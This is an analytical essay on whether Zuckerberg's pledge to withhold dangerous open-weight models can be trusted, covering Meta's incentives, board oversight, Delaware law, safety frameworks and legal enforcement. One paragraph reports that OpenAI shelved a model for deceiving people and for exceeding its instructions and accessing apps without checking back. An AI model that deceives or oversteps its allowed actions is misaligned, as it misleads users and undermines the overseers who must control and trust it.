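Suppose nobody could punish Zuckerberg for releasing a dangerous AI model, and he could rewrite Meta's framework freely. In the earlier model of a founder's choices, he would then withhold the AI model only if B, his gain from releasing it, were smaller than C, the harm and lost reputation he would bear himself. He might still withhold it, either because releasing it would be bad business, which would keep B low, or because breaking his word would lose Meta so much trust that C was high.

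### Why Meta gives models away, and why it keeps them

Zuckerberg's argument in 2024 began with costs. He told Patel that publishing Meta's data-centre hardware designs through the Open Compute Project had attracted more suppliers, lowered prices and saved billions of dollars, according to The Decoder's *Why Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg is willing to give away*. He hoped that outside developers would likewise find cheaper ways to run Meta's models. Because Meta runs them for so many people, even a small improvement that someone else paid for would save it a lot of money.

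He also did not want a few companies with closed models to decide what everyone else could build. If developers worked with Llama, their tools would suit Meta's systems, and Meta would not have to depend on a competitor's. He thought Meta would lose little income by releasing Llama, because it made its money from advertising. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2025), he said that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" as it would for companies that sell access to their models.

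Meta now has that kind of income to consider. Zuckerberg conceded in 2024 that the decision about open release would get harder if the model itself became a product, and it has become one. Meta opened an API to developers in July and also has a programming tool, Muse Code, that runs on its models. A competitor that downloads a model also avoids the cost of training it. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, estimated in 2024 that models would cost $5 billion to $10 billion to train and deploy in the coming years.

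Keeping a model closed protects only part of this investment, because competitors can still imitate it through distillation. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg defended distillation in August on the principle that people may learn from anything they can observe.

Chinese competition pushes Meta back towards open release. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg presented open American models as critical to challenging those of DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese developers that were getting close to the best American systems. Developers won't pay much for a model if they can download an equally good one for free. So Meta gives up little by publishing a model that is no better than the Chinese ones, and it may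 win developers who would otherwise build on them. Alexandr Wang expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and welcomes this, according to Kitson. Meta may still earn something from the model, since the "limited commercial terms" Meta announced make it free for many developers but not all.

European law may add a smaller incentive. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, and Constantin says this exemption rewards Meta's split between open and closed models. But the exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, and Muse Spark Open's licence may be too restrictive to qualify. Muse Glimmer, which is small and has a permissive licence, fits the exemption better.

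Competition therefore determines which models are worth publishing for Meta and which are worth keeping. Each time the best free Chinese model improves, Meta can give away a more capable model of its own without losing much competitive advantage, whether or not models at that level are dangerous.

Meta is probably most tempted to break the promise when it is struggling. Nolan suggests that its return to open models may have been an attempt to regain momentum after its recent ones fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. A struggling company has fewer customers to protect and needs attention. Its model can be the most dangerous one that anyone can download, even if it may look harmless next to much stronger closed models, which run behind their developers' safeguards.

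### What a profitable closure proves

Commercial interest protects the public as long as it favours keeping Meta's best models closed. But when Meta keeps a model closed, as it did with Muse Spark in April, that is weak evidence that Zuckerberg will keep his promise, because the company had a commercial reason to do so anyway.

Suppose an observer thinks Zuckerberg is equally likely to be a promise-keeper, who would keep his word even if Meta lost money by it, or a profit-seeker, who would simply follow profit. If closing a model is also profitable, a promise-keeper might do it 95% of the time and a profit-seeker 90%. Seeing the model stay closed should then raise the observer's confidence that Zuckerberg is a promise-keeper from 50% to about 51%. Four such decisions, if independent, would raise it to only about 55%. If closing the model would instead lose money, so that a profit-seeker would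 do it just 10% of the time, a single closure should raise the observer's confidence from 50% to about 90%.

### Who would stop trusting Meta

A company that deals with the same people year after year has a reason to keep its word even if nobody can sue it. Let v be what their trust is worth to the company each year, and p the chance that they discover a broken promise and withdraw that trust for good. Let t be the number of years before they do so, and δ what a dollar next year is worth today. The company's expected loss is:

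**p × v × δ^t / (1 − δ)**

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a forbidden release would bring a gain of 10, trust is worth 2 a year and δ is 0.9. If people are certain to find out and react after one year, the loss is 18, which exceeds the gain, so the promise holds. If they have only an even chance of finding out and take four years to react, the loss falls to about 6.6, which is less than the gain, and the promise fails.

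Employees could react fastest, since some of them would know the test results before the release. They could resign or talk to a journalist within days, and Meta might then find it harder to recruit safety researchers. Some senior people there already disagree with Zuckerberg in public. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* reports that in July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, asked the US government for a framework for slowing AI development. The column's author is engaged to an Anthropic employee. However, Meta could replace employees who resigned with people who share Zuckerberg's views, and the next release would then meet less resistance.

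Outside developers are much less likely to punish Meta for breaking the promise. A developer who downloads a dangerous model has gained a useful tool and may never see the harm it does elsewhere. Many developers would be angrier if Meta stopped publishing models, so Meta's reputation with them is a reason to release them.

Regulators can do more damage, but they are slow, and Meta works to limit their power. Platformer reports that Meta has created four political action committees to fight state AI laws and plans to spend $65 million in 2026. A scandal could still turn legislators against the company, but any new law would probably apply to its later models, after people had copied the one that caused the scandal.

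Ordinary users have already put up with a lot from Meta. Platformer describes its apps as hugely profitable but "more tolerated than they are admired". People stay because their friends and customers are there, and few would leave because Meta released a model they had never heard of. The people most at risk from a biological weapon might not use Meta's products, in which case they could not punish the company by leaving.

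A broken promise may also go unnoticed for years. Investigators might not learn which model an attacker had used, and even if they did, Meta could say that it had honestly judged the release to be responsible. Outsiders would find it very hard to prove otherwise.

Withdrawing trust after a broken promise works better against unpaid debts than against releases of model weights, because a lender who stops trusting a borrower can limit his losses by refusing the next loan. The threat of lost trust can protect people from a dangerous release only if Zuckerberg takes it seriously beforehand. If he does not, withdrawing trust afterward will protect them only from his later models.

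### The case for a controlling founder

Zuckerberg may be easier to deter than a hired chief executive. In the example where people are certain to react after one year, a manager who expects to leave in five years, and cares only about what happens before then, would count a loss of about 7.4 instead of 18, so he would break the promise for a gain of 10. A founder who expects to run the company for decades would keep it, and he might count the loss as even larger because his name will be attached to the decision for the rest of his life.

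Zuckerberg can also afford to turn down money because shareholders cannot remove him, whereas they might remove a hired manager who refused a profitable release. He kept funding Meta's virtual and augmented reality division, which has lost more than $60 billion since 2020, while many investors complained. If he decided that a model was too dangerous to publish, he could accept a loss on that scale too.

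This is an advantage, but he could use the same freedom to publish a model over shareholders' objections. He paid for virtual reality because he believed in it. He also seems to believe in spreading AI widely, and people now associate his name with open models as well as with safety. Thinking long-term restrains him only if he expects people to remember the release as a mistake. Platformer objects that his essay never explains how he would handle a harm that nobody can learn from gradually, such as an engineered pandemic. If he has not thought that through, he may underestimate how much such a disaster would damage his reputation.

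### What happened to the WhatsApp promises

Zuckerberg has made a reassuring promise before and later found it profitable to depart from it. In February 2014, Facebook (now Meta) agreed to buy WhatsApp for $19 billion. WhatsApp had about 450 million users and was known for collecting very little information about them. Jan Koum, a WhatsApp co-founder, wrote on the company's blog that nothing would change for users, and Zuckerberg said publicly that Facebook would not change plans for how WhatsApp used their data.

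In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers and some information about their activity with Facebook, partly to improve the advertisements they saw there. Existing users had 30 days to opt out of having their data used for advertising, but they could stop the sharing altogether only by leaving WhatsApp. Facebook had changed the rule openly and given notice, which lets a company abandon a promise with little damage to its reputation.

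The European Commission fined Facebook €110 million in May 2017 for giving it misleading information about the WhatsApp purchase. Facebook had said in 2014 that it could not reliably match WhatsApp users to Facebook accounts automatically. The Commission found that this was already technically possible at the time and that Facebook staff knew it. Facebook said its errors were unintentional. The fine was less than 0.5% of its 2016 revenue, and the Commission did not withdraw its approval of the purchase.

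The company also lost WhatsApp's other founder, Brian Acton, who left in 2017 and later told Forbes that he had given up about $850 million in shares by going early. Most users stayed, and WhatsApp grew from about 1 billion users at the start of 2016 to 2 billion four years later. In January 2021 it announced a further change to its privacy policy, which led tens of millions of people to join the rival apps Signal and Telegram. WhatsApp postponed the change by about three months and then went ahead, and by 2025 it had more than 3 billion users.

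Facebook did keep part of what it had offered. WhatsApp extended end-to-end encryption to all its users in 2016, so the company cannot read their messages, and it put no advertisements in the app until 2025, and then only outside chats. Zuckerberg might also feel more strongly about preventing mass deaths than about protecting phone numbers. But the people he had reassured could do little when he changed his mind, and he had correctly judged that most of them would keep using WhatsApp.

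### Promises other developers made to governments

WhatsApp is a single, old case. In 2023, leading AI developers made eight voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and Meta was among the first seven to sign. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find faults. It then checked what 16 companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. A company scored a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

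The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, while Meta was one of six companies that scored at least 60%. The companies did worst on protecting the weights of unreleased models, where the average was 17% and Meta scored zero. The scores reflected what companies disclosed, so Meta may have had good security that it did not describe. The result still matters for Zuckerberg's promise, because withholding a dangerous model does little good if somebody can steal it.

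These pledges were also fairly easy to keep. They covered testing, reporting, security and research, but did not set a level of danger at which a company had to withhold a model, so a company could score 100% without ever having given up a release.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and other developers went further and promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks published by then, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%.

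Stelling and colleagues graded what the companies had written, so a low score does not mean that a company broke its word. But they warned that vague commitments made it hard to determine whether companies had kept them. Vagueness therefore lowers p, the chance that anyone discovers a broken promise, and makes reputation a weaker restraint. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification.

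### When a pledge becomes expensive

Anthropic's pledge to pause demanded more than anything in the White House list. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to stop developing and deploying more capable models if it could not first put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

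Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. Semafor reported that one executive said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", and that a board member contrasted the more flexible policy with being tied to the mast. Anthropic loosened its commitments before it reached the levels of capability at which they might have constrained it.

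Anthropic's old safety policy was less binding than it looked. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was reaching the same capabilities without equivalent ones. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring that a model had reached a threshold. Williams and Freund worry that the company is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they note that some people have lost trust in its commitments. On balance, they still prefer an honest revision to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept.

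Anthropic did keep the less demanding part of its policy. It introduced stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025, and it has promised to maintain them whatever its competitors do. Its record suggests that a voluntary pledge can lead a company to spend money on safeguards, but that the company may revise the pledge if keeping it could mean falling behind. Zuckerberg could likewise justify publishing a dangerous model by saying that Meta would otherwise fall behind Chinese developers.

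OpenAI provided a more encouraging example on September 28, 2026, when it confirmed, after The Wall Street Journal broke the story, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). So the company gave up something it could have sold. The public might not have known without the newspaper's report, and other companies, including Meta, may have shelved models without announcing it.

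OpenAI sacrificed little by holding the model back. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before the announcement, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product. Meta might not have that reason, because an open model that could help someone make a biological weapon might still work well for almost everyone who downloaded it, and the danger would fall on other people.

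OpenAI could also replace the faulty model with a better one within a couple of months. If users can train the safeguards out of an open model, Meta may have no safe version to publish later, and Zuckerberg would have to give up the release permanently.

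## Board approval and other limits inside the company

In September 2026 Zuckerberg said it was up to each AI company to make its own technology safe, and distanced Meta from calls for a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). The credibility of his promise therefore depends heavily on whether anyone inside Meta could stop him from publishing a dangerous model. In August he had announced that the company's board of directors would have a say.

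### What he announced in August

Near the end of the essay Meta published on August 10, Zuckerberg wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be the "sole decision-maker" when companies deploy superintelligence. Meta was therefore setting up a structure for its independent board to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. He acknowledged that Meta is controlled by its founder, but said the chief executives of all the leading AI companies have extensive authority over releases. He encouraged the others to do something similar.

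This is a real change on paper. Under the framework Meta adopted in April, two company officials rate a model and decide whether to deploy it, and the board only oversees compliance in general. If the new arrangement had existed then, those officials would have needed the board's approval to replace "Do not release" with a rule that allows release after safeguards.

Zuckerberg gave the directors clear power over the criteria, but he described their role in each release only as a review. He did not say whether they could stop a model that failed the criteria, or whether they would finish their review before Meta published it. The timing matters most for open weights, because Meta cannot recall them. OpenAI was more explicit in 2024, when it said a board committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved.

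He also left open what sort of document would create the board's role, which affects who could abolish it:

| Where Meta writes the rule | Who could repeal it |
|---|---|
| Board resolution or committee charter | A majority of the directors |
| Company bylaws | A majority of the directors, or Zuckerberg with his own votes |
| Ordinary clause in Meta's charter | The directors and Zuckerberg acting together |

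Meta did not mention its board when it released the weights of Muse Spark Open in October, so it is unclear whether the directors had any role in the release. They may have reviewed the model privately. They may also have approved a new version of the framework, since it had a new title by then.

Axios' *Zuckerberg* reported that Meta had announced the coming release on the same day as the review that was supposed to check it. If the directors did review the release, any director who objected in October would have been asking the company to go back on a public commitment.

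### The people who would review a release

Zuckerberg chairs the twelve-member board, and he did not say whether he would take part in these decisions. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) lists the other eleven directors, who include the heads of Stripe, Dropbox, DoorDash and the Ultimate Fighting Championship, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and two former US Treasury officials. Their published biographies show extensive experience in business, finance and government, but no work on AI safety or biological weapons.

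Meta has two committees that could take on the job. The audit and privacy committee already oversees compliance for generative AI products. The risk and strategy committee advises the board on balancing growth against risk. Meta created it in June 2025, and it met twice that year. Its members are Andreessen, the investors Charles Songhurst and John Arnold, and Dana White of the Ultimate Fighting Championship.

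The full board met eight times in 2025. Between April and mid-October 2026 Meta released at least seven models, so a serious review of each one would take much of the directors' time. They would probably rely on summaries from the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, whose ratings the board was meant to check. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from company officers. To form their own view, the directors would need the raw test results and money to hire outside testers.

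Several directors also have ties to Meta or Zuckerberg. Peggy Alford was chief financial officer of his philanthropic organisation from 2017 to 2019. In 2025 Meta bought an AI company in which Andreessen's firm held a stake. Meta pays Stripe and Dropbox for services and sponsors the Ultimate Fighting Championship. The board considered the business dealings and concluded that they did not interfere with the directors' judgement. It may well be right, since all of these directors are wealthy enough to risk displeasing Zuckerberg.

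The directors' independence matters less than whether they are more cautious than Zuckerberg, because a director who doesn't depend on his money can still approve every model he wants to publish. Similarly, Rogoff's argument for an independent central banker works only if the banker dislikes inflation more than the government does. Andreessen is at least as enthusiastic about AI as Zuckerberg, and wrote in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that slowing AI down would cause deaths.

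### How quickly he could replace them

If all eleven other directors refused to approve a release, Zuckerberg would need seven of the board's twelve votes to overrule them. He has one vote, so he would have to replace six of them.

Zuckerberg could replace directors without waiting for the annual meeting. In Delaware, holders of a majority of the votes can remove a director at any time without giving a reason, unless the company has staggered terms or a few other arrangements. Meta doesn't stagger its directors' terms while Class B shares carry a majority of the votes. He could remove directors by signing a written consent, as he did to approve the new class of stock in October. Federal rules would generally require Meta to notify the other shareholders at least 20 days before the consent took effect. He could therefore have a friendlier board in about three weeks, while a large model takes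 months to build.

Choosing the replacements would be slightly harder. The board can nominate only candidates recommended by a committee of independent directors. But shareholders can also propose candidates, and Zuckerberg has enough votes to elect his own.

Meta's directors would become much harder to replace if Zuckerberg lost his voting majority. The company would automatically switch to three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year, and only the board could fill vacancies. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* reproduces a shareholder proposal to phase out, over seven years or another period the board could justify, the extra votes that some shares carry. If Meta did that, directors would gain this protection when Zuckerberg no longer had enough votes to remove them on his own.

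Zuckerberg would still face consequences for replacing six directors. If a director resigns over a disagreement with the company, federal rules require Meta to disclose the disagreement within four business days, along with any letter from the director about it. Journalists, employees and legislators would learn that the board had thought a model too dangerous. In the model of a founder's choices, this publicity raises both A, the cost of changing the rule, and J, the cost of obtaining a finding that nothing triggered it. The threat of publicity is probably the most useful part of the August arrangement, but it works only if at least one director is willing to protest.

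The committee that negotiated with Zuckerberg over the new stock showed that Meta's directors can resist him. But those directors were protecting other shareholders' money, a job that the law clearly gives them and that investors can sue them for doing badly.

### The directors he cannot easily remove

Some of Meta's directors already have stronger protection from removal because a regulator required it. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty for breaking an earlier promise to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about users' privacy. The settlement also required a committee of independent directors to oversee privacy. Under a revised charter, the FTC (2019) explained, removing members for their good-faith work on the committee required two-thirds of the votes, more than Zuckerberg controlled.

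Removing a privacy director takes two-thirds of the votes, which is still more than Zuckerberg controls. On the April figures, two-thirds is about 3,747 million votes, and he has 3,418 million. He would need another 329 million, or about 15% of the votes held by everyone else. In May, only about 230 million outside votes opposed the proposal for equal voting. If only those shareholders backed him on a removal, he would fail.

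Share buybacks could eventually make this rule ineffective, but that would be extremely expensive. Meta would have to retire about 493 million Class A shares, or 22% of all Class A shares, before Zuckerberg's current holding gave him two-thirds of the votes.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) also required members to have relevant experience and to understand compliance programmes and data protection policies. An equivalent rule for AI releases could require some directors to know about biological weapons or computer security. Meta could copy the rest of the design too, including the two-thirds vote.

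The protection covers directors' actions as members of the privacy committee. If Meta asked the same three people to review AI models, Zuckerberg could argue that he was removing them for something other than their privacy work. Directors still stand for election every year, so he might be able to wait a few months and vote for someone new. The privacy arrangement has lasted partly because it belongs to a 20-year settlement with the FTC that he cannot end by himself. In June 2025 Meta merged the privacy committee into its audit committee but kept the membership requirements.

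### What Delaware law asks of directors and controllers

Directors of a Delaware company owe it a duty of care, which means informing themselves properly before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, which means putting the company and its shareholders ahead of their own interests. Courts usually assume that directors who have no personal stake in a decision made it honestly and sensibly. This presumption, called the business judgment rule, would protect Meta's directors equally well whether they approved a profitable release or blocked it, since they could reasonably think that a disaster would hurt the company in the long run.

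These duties mostly don't protect people outside the company. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a shareholder argued that Meta's directors should consider how its business harmed the rest of the economy, because most of its investors also own shares in many other companies. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2024, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company and need not protect their other investments. An epidemic victim who owns no Meta shares has an even weaker claim to the directors' consideration.

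Delaware courts are stricter when a controlling shareholder gets something that other shareholders do not. If Zuckerberg sold Meta a building he owned, for instance, he might have to prove that the price and the process were entirely fair. Releasing a model's weights is different because every shareholder gains or loses in proportion to their holding. An investor could argue that Zuckerberg had published a model to promote his own philosophy at the company's expense, but that would be very hard to prove.

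Shareholders' best legal route is an oversight claim, often called a Caremark claim after a 1996 case. They have to show that the directors acted in bad faith, either by making no real attempt to set up a system for reporting serious risks or by deliberately ignoring warnings from the one they had. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let such a claim proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream company whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety.

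By that standard, Meta's new review gives its directors some legal protection, since they can point to a process. It could also expose them, because shareholders would have a better case if the minutes showed that testers had warned the board about a model and the directors had approved it without discussion than if nobody had told the board anything. But oversight claims mostly concern companies that broke the law, and courts are reluctant to punish directors for taking a legal business risk that went badly. Any damages would normally go to Meta, not to the people the model had hurt.

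A 2025 Delaware law, SB 21, eased the rules for controlling shareholders. It protects most deals between a company and its controller if either a committee of independent directors or a majority of the other shareholders' votes approves them. Previously a controller often needed both. The law also strengthens the presumption that a director is independent if the board has found that he or she meets the stock exchange's standards, and a controller's vote for a director is not in itself evidence that the director lacks independence. Controllers no longer owe damages for carelessness. A court later upheld the law.

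The law was partly meant to stop companies from leaving Delaware, but they have kept trying. Foley & Lardner count about 49 public companies that asked their shareholders to approve a move between January 2024 and March 2026. Mayer Brown (2026) list the influence of controlling shareholders among the likely reasons. Bloomberg's *Meta Discusses Reincorporating Its Business Outside Delaware* (2025) reported that Meta, which has been a Delaware company since it was founded in 2004, was considering Texas and other states.

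Zuckerberg can change some of the law that governs him, as well as the company's own rules, because he could approve reincorporating Meta in another state with his own votes if its directors proposed it. The Delaware Supreme Court made such moves easier in 2025, when it ruled that the ordinary business judgment rule applied to TripAdvisor's planned move to Nevada, even though the company's controller might face fewer lawsuits there. In Nevada, directors are generally liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or knowingly breaking the law. Texas now lets a public company require shareholders to own up to 3% of its shares before suing on its behalf. At Meta, 3% would be about 76 million shares, far more than almost any investor has. Dropbox, which Meta director Andrew Houston runs, has already moved its incorporation to Nevada, according to Husch Blackwell.

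### Rules he could not repeal alone

If Zuckerberg wanted the board's role to bind him, he could let someone else decide whether to end it. The simplest way would be a clause in Meta's charter. The board would adopt an amendment forbidding the release of any model that failed the approved criteria, and Zuckerberg would vote for it. Changing or removing the clause would require a majority of the votes held by other shareholders. Delaware law allows a charter to require this kind of vote, as long as the clause also protects the voting requirement itself.

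Other shareholders have about 2,200 million votes, so repeal would take 1,100 million. They cast roughly 1,540 million in the May ballot on equal voting. At that turnout, repeal would need about 71% of their votes. Meta would also have to count their votes separately. In April the Illinois State Treasurer (2026) urged shareholders to support a proposal to publish results by share class, but it failed in May.

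Under this design, Zuckerberg would give up only the ability to loosen one rule by himself. That power would go to shareholders who own Meta stock to make money. Most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company, and shareholders might repeal the clause if a competitor were getting ahead. Meta could also transfer its AI work to a new company that the clause did not cover. A careful drafter would require the same separate vote for a transfer, a merger or a move to another state.

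An outsider with no stake in Meta's profits might be a better guardian. Governments have sometimes held a "golden share", which lets its holder veto certain decisions. Britain used them in companies it privatised in the 1980s, and in 2025 the US government received one in U.S. Steel when it allowed Nippon Steel to buy the company. Meta could create one such share, with no dividend and no vote on ordinary business, and give it to a university or a foundation. Meta's charter would require the holder's written consent before the company published any model above a stated level of danger or changed the share's rights.

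This would take the final word on the most important releases away from Zuckerberg, and he could not fire whoever held it. He could still try to influence them. A university that received $50 million a year from Meta for research might be reluctant to refuse him, and a foundation could appoint a new director who agreed with him. Schelling's house buyer faced the same danger when he made his bet with a single third party, because the seller could pay that party to release the buyer. The charter could forbid the holder from selling the share or accepting Meta's money. But an incorruptible holder might be too strict and refuse models no more dangerous than ones already public.

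Founders can instead use special shares to keep control. According to Fortune, when Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it disclosed a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the choice of most directors. A company belonging to Anthropic's seven co-founders holds the share. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board. The trustees are not allowed to hold Anthropic stock directly, so they have less reason than shareholders to favour a risky but profitable release. They influence the company through the directors they elect, who appoint and supervise the chief executive, and do not approve models themselves.

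To copy this, Meta would create a class of stock whose only right was to elect seven of its twelve directors, and put it in a trust. Zuckerberg could choose the first trustees, who would then serve fixed terms and pick their own successors. His shares would elect the other five directors and decide most other questions. If the board refused to approve a model, he could no longer replace a majority of its directors.

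That majority could also dismiss him as chief executive. This arrangement would take more power from him than any other measure discussed here. People would have good reason to believe him if he accepted it, though I would be surprised if he did.

Even this arrangement could fail. Fortune reports that the trust's power has no end date but that Anthropic can amend it. Trustees can also choose timid directors, and directors owe duties to shareholders no matter who elects them. That last problem is smaller at Anthropic because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh the public interest alongside profit. Meta is an ordinary corporation and would have to convert to a public benefit corporation to put its directors under the same duty.

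A trust also protects the people who make decisions, but it leaves the rule itself open to change. In February 2026, when its trust was already in place, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development. The trustees may have thought this sensible. To preserve a particular promise, a founder would need both independent directors and a clause that those directors could not easily rewrite.

### When Facebook let its users vote

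Zuckerberg has twice before set up a body to limit his own power. In February 2009 Facebook's users protested against new terms of service that seemed to give the company permanent rights over their material. He restored the old terms and promised that users could vote on any future proposal that more than 7,000 people commented on. The result would bind the company if at least 30% of active users took part.

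In April 2009 about 666,000 people, or roughly 0.3% of Facebook's 200 million users, voted on new terms that the company had drafted. About three-quarters chose the new terms, and Facebook adopted them despite the low turnout. In June 2012 some 343,000 people voted on changes to its privacy policy, and 87% opposed them. Facebook made the changes anyway, citing the low turnout.

Later that year the company proposed to abolish the votes, arguing that the system rewarded the number of comments over their quality. It put the proposal to a vote under the existing rules. About 669,000 people voted, and 88% of them wanted to keep the system. Facebook had around a billion users by then, so the result would have been binding only if 300 million had voted. The company ended the system that December.

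Facebook followed its own rules throughout, but it had set a threshold that nobody could reach, and the same threshold applied to repeal. Meta's board is less likely to have this problem because all its directors can attend a meeting. But criteria for releasing models could fail in a similar way if Meta defined a forbidden model so narrowly that no real model qualified.

### The Oversight Board

Zuckerberg's second attempt, the Oversight Board, was much more serious. The board began taking cases in October 2020 and hears appeals of Meta's decisions to remove content from Facebook and Instagram or leave it up. Meta must obey its ruling on an individual post unless doing so would break the law. In 2019 the company put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board, and it added $150 million in 2022. The trustees can remove a member for violating the code of conduct, but not for a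 decision about content.

The members have used this independence. In January 2021 they overturned Facebook's decisions in four of their first five cases, and the company restored the posts. That May they upheld its suspension of Donald Trump but objected that it had no end date, and gave the company six months to reconsider. Facebook then limited the suspension to two years.

The Oversight Board's power over Meta's general policies is far weaker, because it can only make recommendations. In January 2025 Zuckerberg ended the company's fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board criticised Meta that April for making the changes hastily, but it could not reverse them, because Zuckerberg had kept the power to rewrite the rules it applied. The board will also need more money from Meta when the trust that funds it runs out.

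Zuckerberg has proposed that Meta's directors approve the rules for AI releases. This would give them a power the Oversight Board lacks, but unlike its members, they have no protection if they displease him. Meta could combine this authority with job protection by giving release reviewers secure terms, their own budget and a binding decision before any model weights are released. Meta would find it much harder to obey these reviewers than the Oversight Board, because shelving a model could mean giving up billions of dollars of work, while restoring a post costs almost nothing.

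## Enforcing the promise through courts, contracts and outside custody

Everyone inside Meta who might object to a release, from the safety staff to the directors, works under rules that Zuckerberg can change. He can't change the rules a judge works under, but a judge can act only when someone with a legal right to sue brings a case. Zuckerberg's 2024 remark gives almost nobody that right. Meta's published framework gives regulators a stronger basis for action, and Meta could go further by signing an agreement that it cannot leave on its own.

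### Contract and reliance

A contract needs an offer, acceptance, and consideration, meaning that each side gives something in exchange. A public statement can be an offer. An English company advertised a £100 reward for anyone who caught influenza after using its "smoke ball" three times a day for two weeks, and said it had put £1,000 in a bank to show its sincerity. Louisa Carlill followed the instructions, fell ill, and won her £100 in court in 1892. The advertisement told readers exactly what to do and what they would get for it. Zuckerberg asked nothing of Patel's audience, so they had no bargain to accept.

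American courts can enforce some promises that were not part of a bargain, under a doctrine called promissory estoppel. The claimant must show a clear promise, reliance on it that the promiser should have expected, and an injustice that only enforcement would prevent. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a woman's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her, and a Yahoo employee said she would personally see that the company dealt with them. A federal appeals court let the woman's claim proceed. The court added that a general policy of monitoring content would not have been enough, and that a company can avoid this kind of liability by disclaiming any intention to be bound. Meta's April proxy statement contains such a disclaimer.

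Most people whom a biological weapon might kill did not rely on the interview. A safety researcher who turned down another job because of it could show reliance, but she would struggle to show that "we feel like it's not responsible" was a clear promise. Even if she won, a court would be more likely to compensate her for lost pay than to block a release.

The framework is much clearer than the interview, since it names risk levels and what Meta must do at each. But as with the interview, Meta was addressing the public and received nothing in return. A business customer whose contract with Meta incorporated the framework would have a far better claim.

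### Deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices. The FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Private citizens cannot sue under Section 5, and for a first offence the FTC can usually get an order but not a fine. Most states have similar laws, and many let their attorneys general seek fines for a first offence.

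A remark to a journalist can fall under these laws. In September 2026 a New Mexico jury found 26 of 29 public statements by Facebook and its executives willfully deceptive. *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that eleven had appeared in major news outlets, and that others came from earnings calls, a developer conference and executives' Facebook posts. Some were about future conduct. *Potential $219 billion penalty* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica obtained data from about 87 million profiles, Facebook promised to audit suspicious apps, ban developers who misused data and notify everyone affected.

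The jury counted 2.1 million violations for each statement in a news outlet, roughly one for every resident of New Mexico, and about 1.4 million for each other statement, for a total of 43.9 million. In October the judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, as Picchi reports in *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion to New Mexico*. That is about $570 per violation, while the law allows up to $5,000. Meta disagrees with the verdict, and the state's attorney general expects that an appeal could take two or three years.

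An attorney general would find Zuckerberg's remark about open weights harder to challenge than the New Mexico statements. Those statements concerned a service that residents used and data they had handed over, whereas few people choose Instagram because of Meta's policy on model weights. The state would also have to show that the remark was misleading when he made it in 2024. A change of mind in 2026 would not prove this, but a 2024 message about his plan to release models regardless of test results might.

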